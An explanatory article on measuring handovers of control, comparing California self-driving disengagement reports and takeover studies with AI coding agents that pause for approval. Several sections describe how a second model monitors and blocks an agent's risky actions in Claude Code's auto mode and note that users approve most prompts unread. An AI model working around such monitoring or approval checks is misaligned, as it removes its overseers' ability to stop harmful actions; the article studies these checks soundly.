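# What self-driving disengagement and takeover data show about measuring when AI should hand back control

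## How control passes from a machine to a person

Some automated systems work without human input for a while and then give control to a person. Self-driving cars do this when they meet a situation they cannot handle. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a command line or an email account, and they give control to a person when they stop and ask. A handover is any transfer of control or a decision from an automated system to a person, whoever starts it.

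Handovers have been recorded for much longer in self-driving cars than in AI agents. California issued its first rules for testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2014, and until April 2026 companies with a testing permit had to tell the state each year how often the self-driving mode had switched off, and why. Meanwhile, researchers put drivers into simulators and test cars to see how quickly they could take back the wheel. Companies have begun to publish similar numbers about AI agents. Whether a low rate of handovers means that a car or an agent works well depends on which events are counted and which go unrecorded.

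### A traffic jam and a deployment

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the "levels" of self-driving, gives an example of a takeover. A car driving itself through a freeway traffic jam reaches a crash scene that its software cannot handle. The car issues a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume driving. The person in the driver's seat takes the wheel and steers around the wreckage.

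*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, describes the steps by which control passes from the car to the driver. The driver may be watching a video when the car reaches the limit of its abilities. The car sends a takeover request and starts to slow down. The driver puts the video aside, works out what is happening on the road and makes a first deliberate input. Experimenters usually detect this input as a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10% of its range. The takeover time is the time from the request to that input. The time budget is how long the driver has before they must be in control.

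Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a fault in a web service and adds "wait until I review before deploying". The agent reads the code, edits it and runs the tests. The next step would be to deploy the change, which would release it to customers. According to Anthropic's documentation, in the agent's "auto mode" a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. This model blocks deployments to live services by default, and it treats the developer's instruction as a further reason to block. The agent cannot lift the block by deciding for itself that the review has happened. It therefore reports that the fix is ready and asks for permission to deploy, and the developer may reply within a minute or much later.

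Escalation is an agent's choice to refer a decision to a person instead of acting. The deployment case is only partly escalation, because the second model would have stopped the agent even if the agent had been about to go ahead. A log that records only "stopped before deploying" does not show whether the agent chose to stop or the second model stopped it.

### Who starts the handover

In both cases the system requested the handover, but often the person acts first. Herrmann's *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of a driver who sees a group of preschoolers approaching while the car parks itself, and pauses the manoeuvre until they have gone by. Herrmann distinguishes this from an emergency stop because the car can resume where it left off. A safety driver, a trained employee who supervises a self-driving test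 vehicle, similarly intervenes on seeing the car drift towards a cyclist. The equivalent with an agent is a user interrupting it while it works.

Experiments deal mostly with takeovers that the car requests, and *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) describes the lack of research on takeovers that drivers start as a notable gap. California's reports included both kinds, because the state defined disengagements to cover failures that the technology detected and moments when safety required the test driver to take over.

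A system can also stop when nobody is ready to take over. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic signals, and driverless Waymo cars stopped in the road before later finishing their trips. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the episode and also reports a complaint from the city's transport authority that unplanned stops had blocked traffic for minutes to hours. In the worst of these cases, a driverless car sits in a live lane until somebody comes to collect it or drives it remotely.

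AI agents may also have nobody to hand control to, as when developers run Claude Code in an automated process. In an ordinary session, the agent goes back to asking the user for permission after three blocked actions in a row. In an unattended run, according to Anthropic, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with whatever else it can do. This is safer than a car stranded on a tram line, but the developer may later find that the agent skipped an essential step.

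### Who has to be ready

SAE International's standard has six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 are the ones that matter for handovers, and they differ mainly in who has to be ready to drive.

- **Level 2.** The car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and act on anything the system misses, warning or no warning.
- **Level 3.** The car does all of the driving under set conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway. The person may look away but has to respond when the car asks. "When the feature requests, you must drive" is how SAE International (2021) puts it on a one-page chart. The car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, and if the person never responds, the vehicle may brake to a halt in its lane.
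- **Level 4.** The car also copes with its own failures, by bringing itself to a safe stop. Nobody has to be ready, and there may be nobody on board. Such a car may still suggest that a passenger resume driving when the motorway ends. The standard does not count that as a takeover request, because the car will stop safely even if the passenger is asleep.

The levels describe the role that the design gives a person, not what the person is doing. A Level 2 driver who ignores the road still has the role of watching it.

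A car intended for Level 4 often carries a safety driver during testing, who does the work of a very attentive Level 2 driver. In the year to November 2025, companies logged more than 9 million test miles in California. About 4.2 million of those were driverless, so somewhat over half still had a person at the wheel. Disengagement reports, one of the two main bodies of driving evidence, therefore come largely from trained staff who were already watching the road. Takeover experiments, the other main body, mostly put people in the position of a Level 3 user, who is allowed to look elsewhere.

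BMW's Level 3 system for the 7 Series worked at up to 60 km/h, and BMW Group told drivers to be ready to resume driving within a few seconds, for instance at roadworks. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (February 2026) reported that BMW would drop the system from the updated model because it was expensive and drivers could use it in only a few situations. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* adds that BMW saw little demand for the option, which cost 6,000 euros, and that Mercedes-Benz had already removed its own system from the updated S-Class. Much of the research on takeovers therefore describes a kind of car that few people can now buy new. It is still useful for agents, whose users are similarly free to do something else but must be ready to take over when needed.

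### Needed or not, made or not

Judging handovers depends on whether the situation called for a person and whether the system passed control to one, which gives four combinations at any moment of automated work.

| | The situation called for a person | The system would have managed |
|---|---|---|
| **The system handed over** | Needed handover | Unneeded handover |
| **The system carried on** | Missed handover | Correct continuation |

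The crash scene in the traffic jam is an example of a needed handover. An unneeded handover caused a crash in California in October 2021, when a Pony.ai test car hit a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its self-driving system shutting down. According to the California State Assembly, federal investigators traced the shutdown to diagnostic code that could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location.

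In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. This was a missed handover, because the car should have stayed where it was and let a person decide what to do next.

Correct continuation makes up nearly all the rest of the driving. It is hard to count because driving isn't divided into separate decisions, which is one reason to report handovers per mile. AI agents offer a more natural unit, the individual action. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a paper on how language models choose between acting and escalating, points out that every tool call or committed change is also an implicit decision not to ask.

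Now take the raw rate. Exposure is the amount of activity over which events are counted, such as miles or tool calls, and the raw rate is

handover rate = (needed handovers + unneeded handovers) ÷ exposure.

It adds up the top row of the table. Missed handovers appear nowhere in it. Some invented figures show how much that hides. Three systems each make 1,000 decisions, of which 50 call for a person:

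| System | Needed handovers | Unneeded handovers | Missed handovers | Handover rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| B | 10 | 40 | 40 | 5% |
| C | 20 | 0 | 30 | 2% |

A and B have the same handover rate, but B misses eight times as many of the cases that matter. C would top any ranking by fewest handovers, but it misses six times as many of those cases as A. A rate that falls from one year to the next is just as ambiguous. The system may be coping with more situations, raising fewer false alarms, or missing more cases where it should hand over control.

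A count that also includes handovers started by people captures some of the cases where the car should have handed over control but did not, such as when a safety driver grabs the wheel just in time. But it also includes times when a nervous driver took over unnecessarily, and it omits every miss that the driver failed to notice. Separating necessary takeovers from unnecessary ones requires knowing what the car would have done if left alone, which no log records directly.

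The cells also affect one another. Liang and colleagues cite work in which drivers took very early requests for false alarms, which is dangerous if they then decide not to respond. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the same problem for agents. Users who get too many approval prompts click "approve" by reflex, while too few prompts leave the agent able to do irreversible damage. Many unneeded handovers may therefore make the needed ones less effective. The table also doesn't account for lateness, so a request that reaches the driver half a second before impact sits in the same cell as one that comes in good time.

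### Where agents differ from cars

The table applies to both cars and agents, but their circumstances differ, most obviously in how long they can wait for a person. Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 520 takeover cases from the literature, with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. For 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, they calculate an average of 1.14 seconds. A car at speed can wait only seconds for its driver, and even a stationary one is an obstacle. An agent usually can wait. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that pause, notify a person by email or chat message, and resume once they have approval. But the person may have to catch up on hours of work before they can understand the agent's question. Most stretches of agent work are still short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put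 the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, at about 45 seconds. However, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, and by August some companies were leaving agents to work overnight.

A safety driver is in the car to monitor it, but an agent's user has often gone to do something else. Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026) describes human review as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once. Users who are present may not be paying attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The exact figure deserves some caution,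 because the testers had no code of their own at stake and Anthropic was arguing for fewer prompts. Even so, somebody who approves without reading has not really taken control, and a count of prompts would still record a handover.

Unlike a car collision, much of what a coding agent does can be undone. A developer can let it edit files freely and review the changes afterwards, so a missed handover takes an hour to repair. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, mostly without information about what happened downstream. If the figure is roughly right, the danger from missed handovers is concentrated in a small fraction of an agent's actions, and an average over all its actions will give very little information about that fraction. Anthropic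 still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Driving is also a single task. Roads and weather vary, but one mile of driving is more comparable to another than one AI task is to another. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and the rest were spread over customer service, sales, finance and other work. A rate that combines refund requests with database migrations has no clear unit.

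AI agents also stop for more varied reasons than cars do. A car hands over control because it cannot, or soon will not be able to, drive on. When Anthropic sorted the reasons why Claude Code stopped, the most common, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, while requests for approval before an action made up 11%. Many of those stops had little to do with the agent's competence. The agent may have been able to build either version and only needed the user to choose. Whether such a handover was needed depends on that user's preferences, so it can't be determined on a test track.

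## What a disengagement report counts

Each row in a California disengagement report describes a road event that a company noticed, judged reportable and put into words. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues reconstruct one such event from Waymo's filings. A Waymo test car was driving itself at an intersection in Mountain View when a pedestrian started to cross. The car decided to yield but did not stop, so the safety driver took over as a precaution. A car ahead was also yielding and another was changing lanes just behind, so the driver could do little except brake, and the car behind rear-ended the Waymo.

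### From the road to the public table

A legal definition determined whether a switch-off of the self-driving mode belonged in Waymo's annual report. Under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, a switch-off counted "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safe operation "requires" the test driver to switch the mode off and "take immediate manual control". For a car with nobody at the wheel, it also counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

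The reporting rule does not define "failure". Self-driving cars check themselves thousands of times a second, according to Waymo's second annual report (2016), and somebody has to decide which failed checks are serious enough to report. Waymo counted mainly broken communication between the main and backup systems, odd readings of the car's position or acceleration, and anomalies in the monitoring of steering and braking. Its cars also handed back control on many other occasions that the company did not regard as failures.

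The word "requires" is even more open to interpretation. Waymo's drivers took over whenever they had any doubt about safety, and sometimes to make the ride smoother or let traffic flow. The cars switched out of self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, but Waymo reported 124 of these switch-offs for the year to November 2016. So for every takeover by a driver, somebody at the company decided afterwards whether safe operation had required it.

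California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has described the rule in two incompatible ways. When it adopted the definition, it explained, in a passage that Waymo quotes, that companies should not report "each common or routine disengagement". California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the rules that replaced the reports in 2026 describes the old requirement as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". Under the second description, Waymo should have filed many thousands of entries instead of 124.

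For each event it decided to count, a company added a row to a form due each January 1, covering the twelve months through November. The row listed the type of road, whether a driver was on board, who started the disengagement and what caused it. The state wanted the cause described in language a non-technical person could follow, but supplied no list to choose from.

Waymo used stock phrases for the causes of disengagements. Banerjee and colleagues could narrow the Mountain View event only to two of them, one for a "recklessly behaving road user" and one for an incorrect prediction of how others would behave. The first puts the blame on someone else in the street, and the second on Waymo's software. Legally, the driver behind had caused the crash, but Banerjee and colleagues blamed the car's perception system for not keeping up with the scene.

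The descriptions still lacked detail years later. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found only 312 different descriptions among the 6,584 entries for 2023, because each company generally worked from its own templates. One description gives the root cause as "object, lane detection or other issue". Ward also mentions researchers who tried to turn the reports into virtual test scenarios and found that many entries had too little information to reconstruct what had happened.

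### Google's first report

Google's first report covered the 14 months to November 2015 and listed 341 disengagements over 424,331 miles. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that wanted a licensed driver behind the wheel of these cars, published a breakdown of the causes. Google attributed 272 disengagements to technology failures, including broken wires and anomalies in sensor readings, steering or braking. Safety drivers initiated the other 69 for safety reasons. Google concluded that in 13 of these, the driver had prevented the car from hitting another object.

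People drew different conclusions from these numbers. Consumer Watchdog's John Simpson cited the 272 and the 69 as evidence against Google's plan for a car with no steering wheel. The Next Web's *Google's self driving cars failed 272 times and had 13 near misses* (2016) said the cars would have crashed 13 times without a human driver.

Not all of the 272 failures were dangerous. The essay *What do California disengagement reports tell us* explains that modern software runs many diagnostic tests, and when one fails, the program usually logs a warning or passes the problem to code that handles it. A company testing a self-driving car would rather have the car disengage, to be safe. The number of failures therefore depends heavily on how sensitive the company makes its diagnostic tests.

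Another weakness is that Google inferred the 13 contacts by simulating what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. A "contact" could be anything from a harmless touch to a serious crash. All 13 came from the 69 events that drivers started, so they don't show how many of the 272 failures would have ended badly with a slower driver.

### Replaying an event without the driver

To decide whether a takeover was needed, engineers have to estimate what the car would have done without it. Waymo's cars automatically record the events leading up to each takeover, and engineers replay them in a simulator without the driver's intervention. The simulator predicts how the car would have behaved and where the pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles would have gone. It can also run thousands of variations in which the road users move at slightly different times, speeds and angles.

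Waymo used the results to pick out events with "safety significance". *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Waymo therefore disregards disengagements in its public reporting if nothing bad would have happened afterward. In effect, Waymo reads the law to mean that safe operation "requires" a takeover only if the takeover still looks necessary in hindsight. The safety driver may have had good reason to think it was necessary at the time.

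It is also unclear what should count as bad. *What do California disengagement reports tell us* lists a range of things a replay might reveal. The driver may have been overcautious, or the car may have been about to block traffic without endangering anybody, or to cause a fatal collision. Cases between these extremes are harder to judge, such as a car that weaves out of its lane when nobody else is there. The mistake would have done no harm on that occasion, but it could cause a crash on a busier road.

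The biggest assumption in a replay is about how other road users behave. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that if they follow their recorded paths exactly, they don't react when the simulated car does something different. Engineers can give them a behaviour model so that they react, but then they may no longer do what caused the takeover.

The Mountain View crash shows how much a replay's assumptions could matter. Suppose a replay has the Waymo stopping for the pedestrian by itself, a little late. Whether the car behind still hits it depends on how hard the simulated Waymo brakes and how quickly the simulated driver behind responds. Depending on those assumptions, the takeover could be judged unnecessary or a good decision that came too late. A replay also depends on what the car recorded. If the sensors missed a cyclist, the simulation can't show a collision with that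 cyclist.

Zhou and colleagues propose a way to sort disengagements automatically. They want to separate failures of the driving policy, the part of the software that chooses how the car moves, from "casual" disengagements, in which the driver simply felt like taking over. Their method works backwards from the takeover:

1. A model trained on the policy's past driving generates 1,000 possible positions for each nearby road user about a second ahead.
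2. The method estimates how probable the road user's actual position was, given those 1,000.
3. If the probability is below 0.01%, the method treats the behaviour as something the policy had hardly met before, and marks the earliest such moment as the start of the reason for the takeover.
4. If no road user did anything so unusual, it labels the disengagement casual.

The method correctly labelled 2,221 of 2,400 causal cases (92.5%). The figure rose to 99.7% when Zhou and colleagues assumed that only objects within 20 metres could cause a disengagement. They also simulated 600 cases in which the perception system missed rubbish in the road, so the driving policy was not at fault. The method correctly found no cause in the policy in 568 of these cases (94.7%).

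These results are weaker than they look. The 2,400 "casual disengagements" were moments of normal driving when no driver had taken over, and Zhou and colleagues assumed that a takeover there would have been casual. They also give no matching success rate for real policy failures. A program that called every disengagement casual would score 100% on both tests. The method would also tend to miss a policy that drives badly in familiar traffic, because it detects only unusual behaviour by others. If the question is whether a person was needed, the rubbish cases should count as necessary takeovers, because somebody had to stop the car even though the policy may not have been at fault.

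### Apple changes its filter

Apple tested self-driving cars in California while working on a car of its own, and it changed which disengagements it reported. AppleInsider's *Apple's self driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV* quotes the company's explanation. Apple's drivers had to take over whenever the car met a situation beyond its proven abilities, such as a construction zone or an approaching emergency vehicle. The software also gave back control whenever it detected an error. Apple reported all of these events up to June 2018, and called this approach "over-inclusive".

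From July 2018, Apple reported only "Important Disengagements", meaning those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from *Apple more than doubled road tests of autonomous cars in 2020* (Gurman and Welch, 2021).

| Period | What Apple reported | Events | Miles | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | Every takeover and software disengagement | 76,557 | 24,604 | 0.3 |
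| July to November 2018 | "Important Disengagements" only | 28 | 56,135 | 2,005 |
| 2019 | Disengagements in its annual report | 64 | 7,544 | 118 |
| 2020 | Disengagements in its annual report | 130 | 18,805 | 145 |

MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) gives Apple's rate on the full data as one disengagement per 1.1 miles, a figure that combines two ways of counting. Nearly all of the disengagements come from the months when Apple reported everything, while most of the miles come from the months when it reported almost nothing. This makes it misleading to compare the figure with the 2019 rate of one per 118 miles, which would suggest a hundredfold improvement in a year. When Apple was reporting everything, its cars disengaged about three times per mile.

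The change of filter in July 2018 changed the figure by a factor of more than 6,000. The cars may also have improved that summer, but nobody can tell from these numbers. Apple had told the state that it expected to keep reporting important disengagements. If it did, its cars went from one every 2,005 miles to one every 118 miles in 2019. They may have got worse or driven harder routes, or Apple may have interpreted "important" more broadly. Comparing 2019 with 2020 seems safer, though that also assumes the filter didn't change.

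### Sorting the causes

To find out which parts of the cars were failing, Banerjee and colleagues collected 5,328 disengagements that manufacturers had reported between September 2014 and November 2016. They converted the scanned pages to text and built a dictionary of phrases that indicated different types of fault. A program then assigned each description to the type with which it shared the most keywords. For example, it classified a frozen software module as a computing fault and a car that "didn't see the lead vehicle" as a recognition fault. The researchers attributed 64% of disengagements to machine learning (44% to perception and 20% to planning and control) and about 34% to hardware and conventional software problems.

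The 64% depends partly on how the researchers defined their categories. They counted construction zones, cyclists, emergency vehicles and bad weather as perception problems, because the car has to interpret its surroundings. So they classified an entry in which Waymo blamed a reckless road user as a machine-learning fault.

The figure also seems to describe far fewer than 5,328 events. Banerjee and colleagues break down causes for only five manufacturers, and they ignored Tesla because they could not classify most of its entries. The other four (Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen and Waymo) together reported 1,431 disengagements. Weighting each company's percentages by its number of disengagements gives 43% for perception, 22% for planning and control, and 33% for computing faults. These results are close enough to the published shares to suggest that the published shares are based on those 1,431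 events, about a quarter of the 5,328.

Khan and colleagues sorted the reports for 2022 and 2023 by reading each distinct description themselves. They used seven categories, divided into 38 more specific problems.

| Category | Typical problem | Share of reports with a known cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Misjudging what other road users will do | 24% |
| Planning | Choosing a poor path or failing to yield | 21% |
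| Perception | Missing or misreading objects, lanes or traffic lights | 17% |
| System | Hardware or software faults | 17% |
| Control | Poor lane keeping, braking or speed control | 11% |
| Localization | Errors in the map or the car's position | 9% |
| Outside the self-driving system | Illegal manoeuvres by others, construction zones | 1% |

Khan and colleagues warn that the descriptions mostly show what the car did badly, not the root cause. Planning problems fell from 30% of reports in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while prediction problems rose from 19% to about 31%. Much of this change came from Apple, which filed 73% of all reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Within Apple's own reports, planning problems fell from 32% to 8% and prediction problems rose from 25% to 60%. Apple's cars may have changed that much, but companies also wrote the prompts that safety drivers used to describe each event,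 and Khan and colleagues noticed that some of those prompts had changed between the two years.

They also tested whether AI could do the sorting. Given examples from 2022, Google's Gemini Pro model chose the same category as the human readers for 95% of the 2023 reports. Agreement fell to between 74% and 78% when each distinct description counted only once, largely because a few stock sentences appear repeatedly in the reports.

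It should be easier to establish who started a disengagement than why. Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, found that test drivers started 77% of about 39,000 disengagements from 2019 to 2022. Khan and colleagues put the drivers' share at 86% for 2022 and 2023. In Google's first report, it was 20%. A year later it was roughly two thirds, mainly because the rate of detected technology failures fell by 89% while the rate of driver-started events fell by 19%.

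The 77% depends on the drivers' instructions as well as on the cars, so it doesn't show that people caught three quarters of the cars' errors. Companies told safety drivers to take over if they had any doubt, and Khan and colleagues note that many did so out of an abundance of caution. When a driver takes over early, nobody finds out whether the car would have detected the problem and asked for help a moment later.

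Many reports of driver-started events give no cause. The largest class in Kohanpour and colleagues' data, at 39%, is "operator takeover", which only repeats that a person took over. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of 159,840 disengagements up to November 2018. Its researchers dropped about 147,000 reports from two companies because those companies had used the phrase for every driver-started event. Further exclusions left 5,731 disengagements to study.

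### The last full year

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) reports more than 9 million test miles on public roads from December 2024 to November 2025, the last full reporting year. Nearly half of those miles were driverless, according to the California State Assembly. The DMV cautions that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

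The total leaves out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and any system below Level 3. It also leaves out cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers for rides. When a company moved cars from testing into service, the total no longer included their disengagements. This was a large omission, since Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers, according to the California State Assembly.

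The old definition fits even driverless test miles poorly, because there is no safety driver on board, and safety drivers are the most common source of disengagements. A car that stops in a traffic lane with its self-driving system still running has not clearly disengaged, although somebody may have to come and move it. The California State Assembly notes that the DMV knew about such stops only from social media and news reports.

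## What miles per disengagement can and cannot show

Two companies that report the same number of disengagements may have driven very different distances. The disengagement rate accounts for this by dividing the reported disengagements by the miles driven in self-driving mode. Miles per disengagement is the inverse of that rate.

Miles per disengagement and disengagements per mile contain the same information, but miles per disengagement is easier to misread. A company that goes from 10,000 to 20,000 miles per disengagement has one fewer disengagement every 20,000 miles. A company that goes from 100 to 200 has a hundred fewer over the same distance, but its change looks tiny when both companies are on the same linear chart.

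### How much one event can show

In the year to November 2016, BMW's test cars drove 638 miles in California with one reported disengagement, according to the filings that Banerjee and colleagues compiled. Nissan's cars averaged 141 miles per disengagement, far fewer than BMW's. But BMW's figure is based on a single disengagement, so it may be due to luck.

A Poisson model gives a measure of the luck. It assumes that disengagements happen independently and at a constant rate. If a company should expect μ events over its miles, the probability of exactly n events is

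P(n) = e^(−μ) × μ^n ÷ n!

A 95% interval covers the values of μ that fit reasonably well with the observed count. If BMW should have expected more than 5.57 events, the chance of seeing one or none would have been below 2.5%. If it should have expected fewer than 0.025, the chance of seeing any at all would have been below 2.5%. Dividing 638 miles by these two limits gives a range from about 115 to 25,000 miles per disengagement. The same calculation for other companies' filings that year gives:

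| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 635,868 | 5,170 | 4,300 to 6,200 |
| BMW | 1 | 638 | 638 | 115 to 25,000 |
| Ford | 3 | 590 | 197 | 67 to 950 |
| Nissan | 29 | 4,099 | 141 | 98 to 211 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 336 | 673 | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

BMW and Mercedes-Benz drove almost the same distance, but the Mercedes-Benz figure is more precise because it is based on 336 disengagements, while BMW's is based on one. Waymo's interval fits inside BMW's, so these records can't show whether Waymo's or BMW's cars disengaged less often. Without its one disengagement, BMW would have had infinite miles per disengagement. Even then, cars with a true rate as high as one disengagement per 213 miles would have had a 5% chance of driving BMW's total distance without any.

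The intervals are too narrow if events come in clusters, as when one bad software release causes dozens of disengagements in a week. They also account only for chance, not for changes in what a company reports, such as Apple's in 2018.

### Several averages from the same records

Suppose one test car drives 1,000 miles with one disengagement and another drives 100 miles with ten. Dividing total miles by total disengagements gives 100 miles per disengagement. Averaging the two cars' miles per disengagement, 1,000 and 10, gives 505. Averaging their disengagements per mile and inverting the result gives about 20. All three calculations are valid, but only the first describes what happened over the fleet's total mileage.

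The same problem affects the data that Banerjee and colleagues collected. The companies drove 1,116,605 miles in total and had 5,328 disengagements, or 210 miles per disengagement. They report an average of 262 miles because they averaged across cars and manufacturers.

Neither number describes any particular company. Waymo drove 95% of the miles but reported only 9% of the disengagements, while Bosch and Mercedes-Benz drove 0.4% of the miles and reported 64%. Leaving out Bosch and Mercedes-Benz raises the pooled figure from 210 to 585 miles per disengagement. Bosch alone reported more than a third of all disengagements, and it classed all of them as planned tests.

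The choice of average also affects the study's most striking result, that self-driving cars were 15 to 4,000 times as likely as human drivers to crash over the same distance. The upper figure is for Cruise. Banerjee and colleagues divided the disengagement rate of Cruise's median car by the company's number of disengagements per crash, which gives one crash per 113 miles. But Cruise reported 14 crashes in 10,015 miles, or one per 715 miles. At that rate, its cars crashed about 700 times as often as the study's human benchmark of one crash per 500,000 miles. The benchmark covers only crashes on highways and freeways, while companies had to report every collision involving their test cars on any road.

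### The same software on different roads

Suppose companies A and B use identical software that disengages once per 10,000 miles on freeways and once per 1,000 miles in cities. Company A does 90% of its driving on freeways and company B does 10%. Company C also does 90% of its driving on freeways, but its software disengages twice as often on both kinds of road.

| Company | Freeway events per 10,000 miles driven | City events per 10,000 miles driven | Total | Miles per disengagement |
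|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5,260 |
| B | 0.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 1,100 |
| C | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2,630 |

A's figure is nearly five times B's, although they use the same software. C's figure is also well above B's, although C's software is worse everywhere. A company could therefore improve its figure by moving its cars to the freeway, and a company that chooses to test on hard streets will look bad.

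The standard correction is to calculate a separate rate for each type of road and then apply the same mix of roads to every company. With half the miles on each type, A and B would both average about 1,820 miles per disengagement and C would average 910. But California's annual reports gave the type of road only for disengagements. They listed miles as a monthly total for each car, so nobody outside a company could calculate its rate for each type of road.

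Road type accounts for only part of the difference. Banerjee and colleagues point out that some companies may have tested more at night or in bad weather, and that not all companies reported the conditions.

### Why a rate falls

Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems. Waymo's disengagement rate fell by 76% between its first annual report and its second. Under the Poisson model, the 95% interval for the fall is roughly 70% to 80%, so chance cannot explain it.

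A rise in miles per disengagement may mean that the software improved. It may also mean that the cars drove easier routes, that safety drivers came to trust the cars and took over less readily, or that the company became stricter about which events it counted as disengagements. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025) found that reported disengagements in California declined even as the distance driven increased. The paper describes this as a possible sign of better technology, but notes that companies tested under different conditions and did not report consistently.

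Separating the disengagements started by drivers from those started by the technology can help narrow down why the total fell. If drivers had come to trust the technology more, the disengagements they started should have fallen most. But at Waymo, most of the drop was in failures that the technology detected, so growing trust among drivers explains little of it. The other possible explanations are more reliable hardware and software, less sensitive diagnostic checks, and a narrower view of which failed checks to report. An outsider would need the full log of failed checks to tell these apart.

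Trust could have a larger effect on other companies' figures. When a driver who trusts the car waits a second longer to take over, the car will sometimes resolve the problem itself, which removes an unneeded handover from the count. At other times the driver will wait too long. The disengagement rate falls in both cases, and only a record of near misses and crashes would distinguish them.

### Separating the trend from the mileage

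A company might have ten disengagements over 10,000 miles in January and twelve over 24,000 miles in June. The count has risen by a fifth, but the rate per mile has halved. Recurrent-event models can track this rate over time when mileage varies by car and month.

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, applied these models to four companies' reports from December 2017 to November 2019. Earlier reports gave only monthly totals, but these gave the date of each disengagement. For car i on day t, the model is

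λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the company's underlying disengagement rate per thousand miles. Their product is the expected number of disengagements for that car that day. A car that stays in the garage has an xᵢ(t) of zero, so its lack of disengagements doesn't lower the company's estimated rate.

Hong and colleagues then looked for the curve λ₀(t) that made the actual dates of the disengagements most probable. They tried three standard curves from software reliability research, and a much more flexible one to check whether the patterns they found were only a result of the standard curves' shapes.

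| Company | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement over both years | Rate per 1,000 miles, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 12,100 | about 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 154 | 8,300 | about 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 4,400 | about 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 58 | 1,700 | about 0.6 throughout |

Waymo's two-year average is much better than Cruise's because Cruise started out much worse. The curves show that the two had about the same rate by the end of the period.

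Pony AI's apparent hundredfold improvement is far less certain. All of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about 10 miles a day, so the starting rate is based on very little driving. The standard curves also fitted Pony AI's record poorly. Within each fleet, Hong and colleagues found little sign that some cars were more prone to disengage than others after adjusting for mileage, which supports treating a company's cars as one group.

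They interpret a falling λ₀(t) as an improvement in the technology. But the model only removes the effect of mileage. Their data had nothing on road type or speed, so a move to easier roads would lower λ₀(t) just as better software would. With suitable records, a researcher could extend the model:

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t) × e^(β × zᵢ(t))

If zᵢ(t) is the share of city driving, β measures how much city driving raises the rate, and λ₀(t) gives the trend for a constant mix of roads. A change in the reporting rule is harder to adjust for. If a company changes its reporting rule and its software in the same month, no model can separate their effects on the rate.

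### Whether disengagements predict crashes

Crashes measure safety more directly than disengagements do, but they are rare. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* cites a calculation that self-driving cars would need to drive at least 5 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that they fail less often than human drivers. Disengagements are much more common, so they would be a useful substitute if they predicted crashes.

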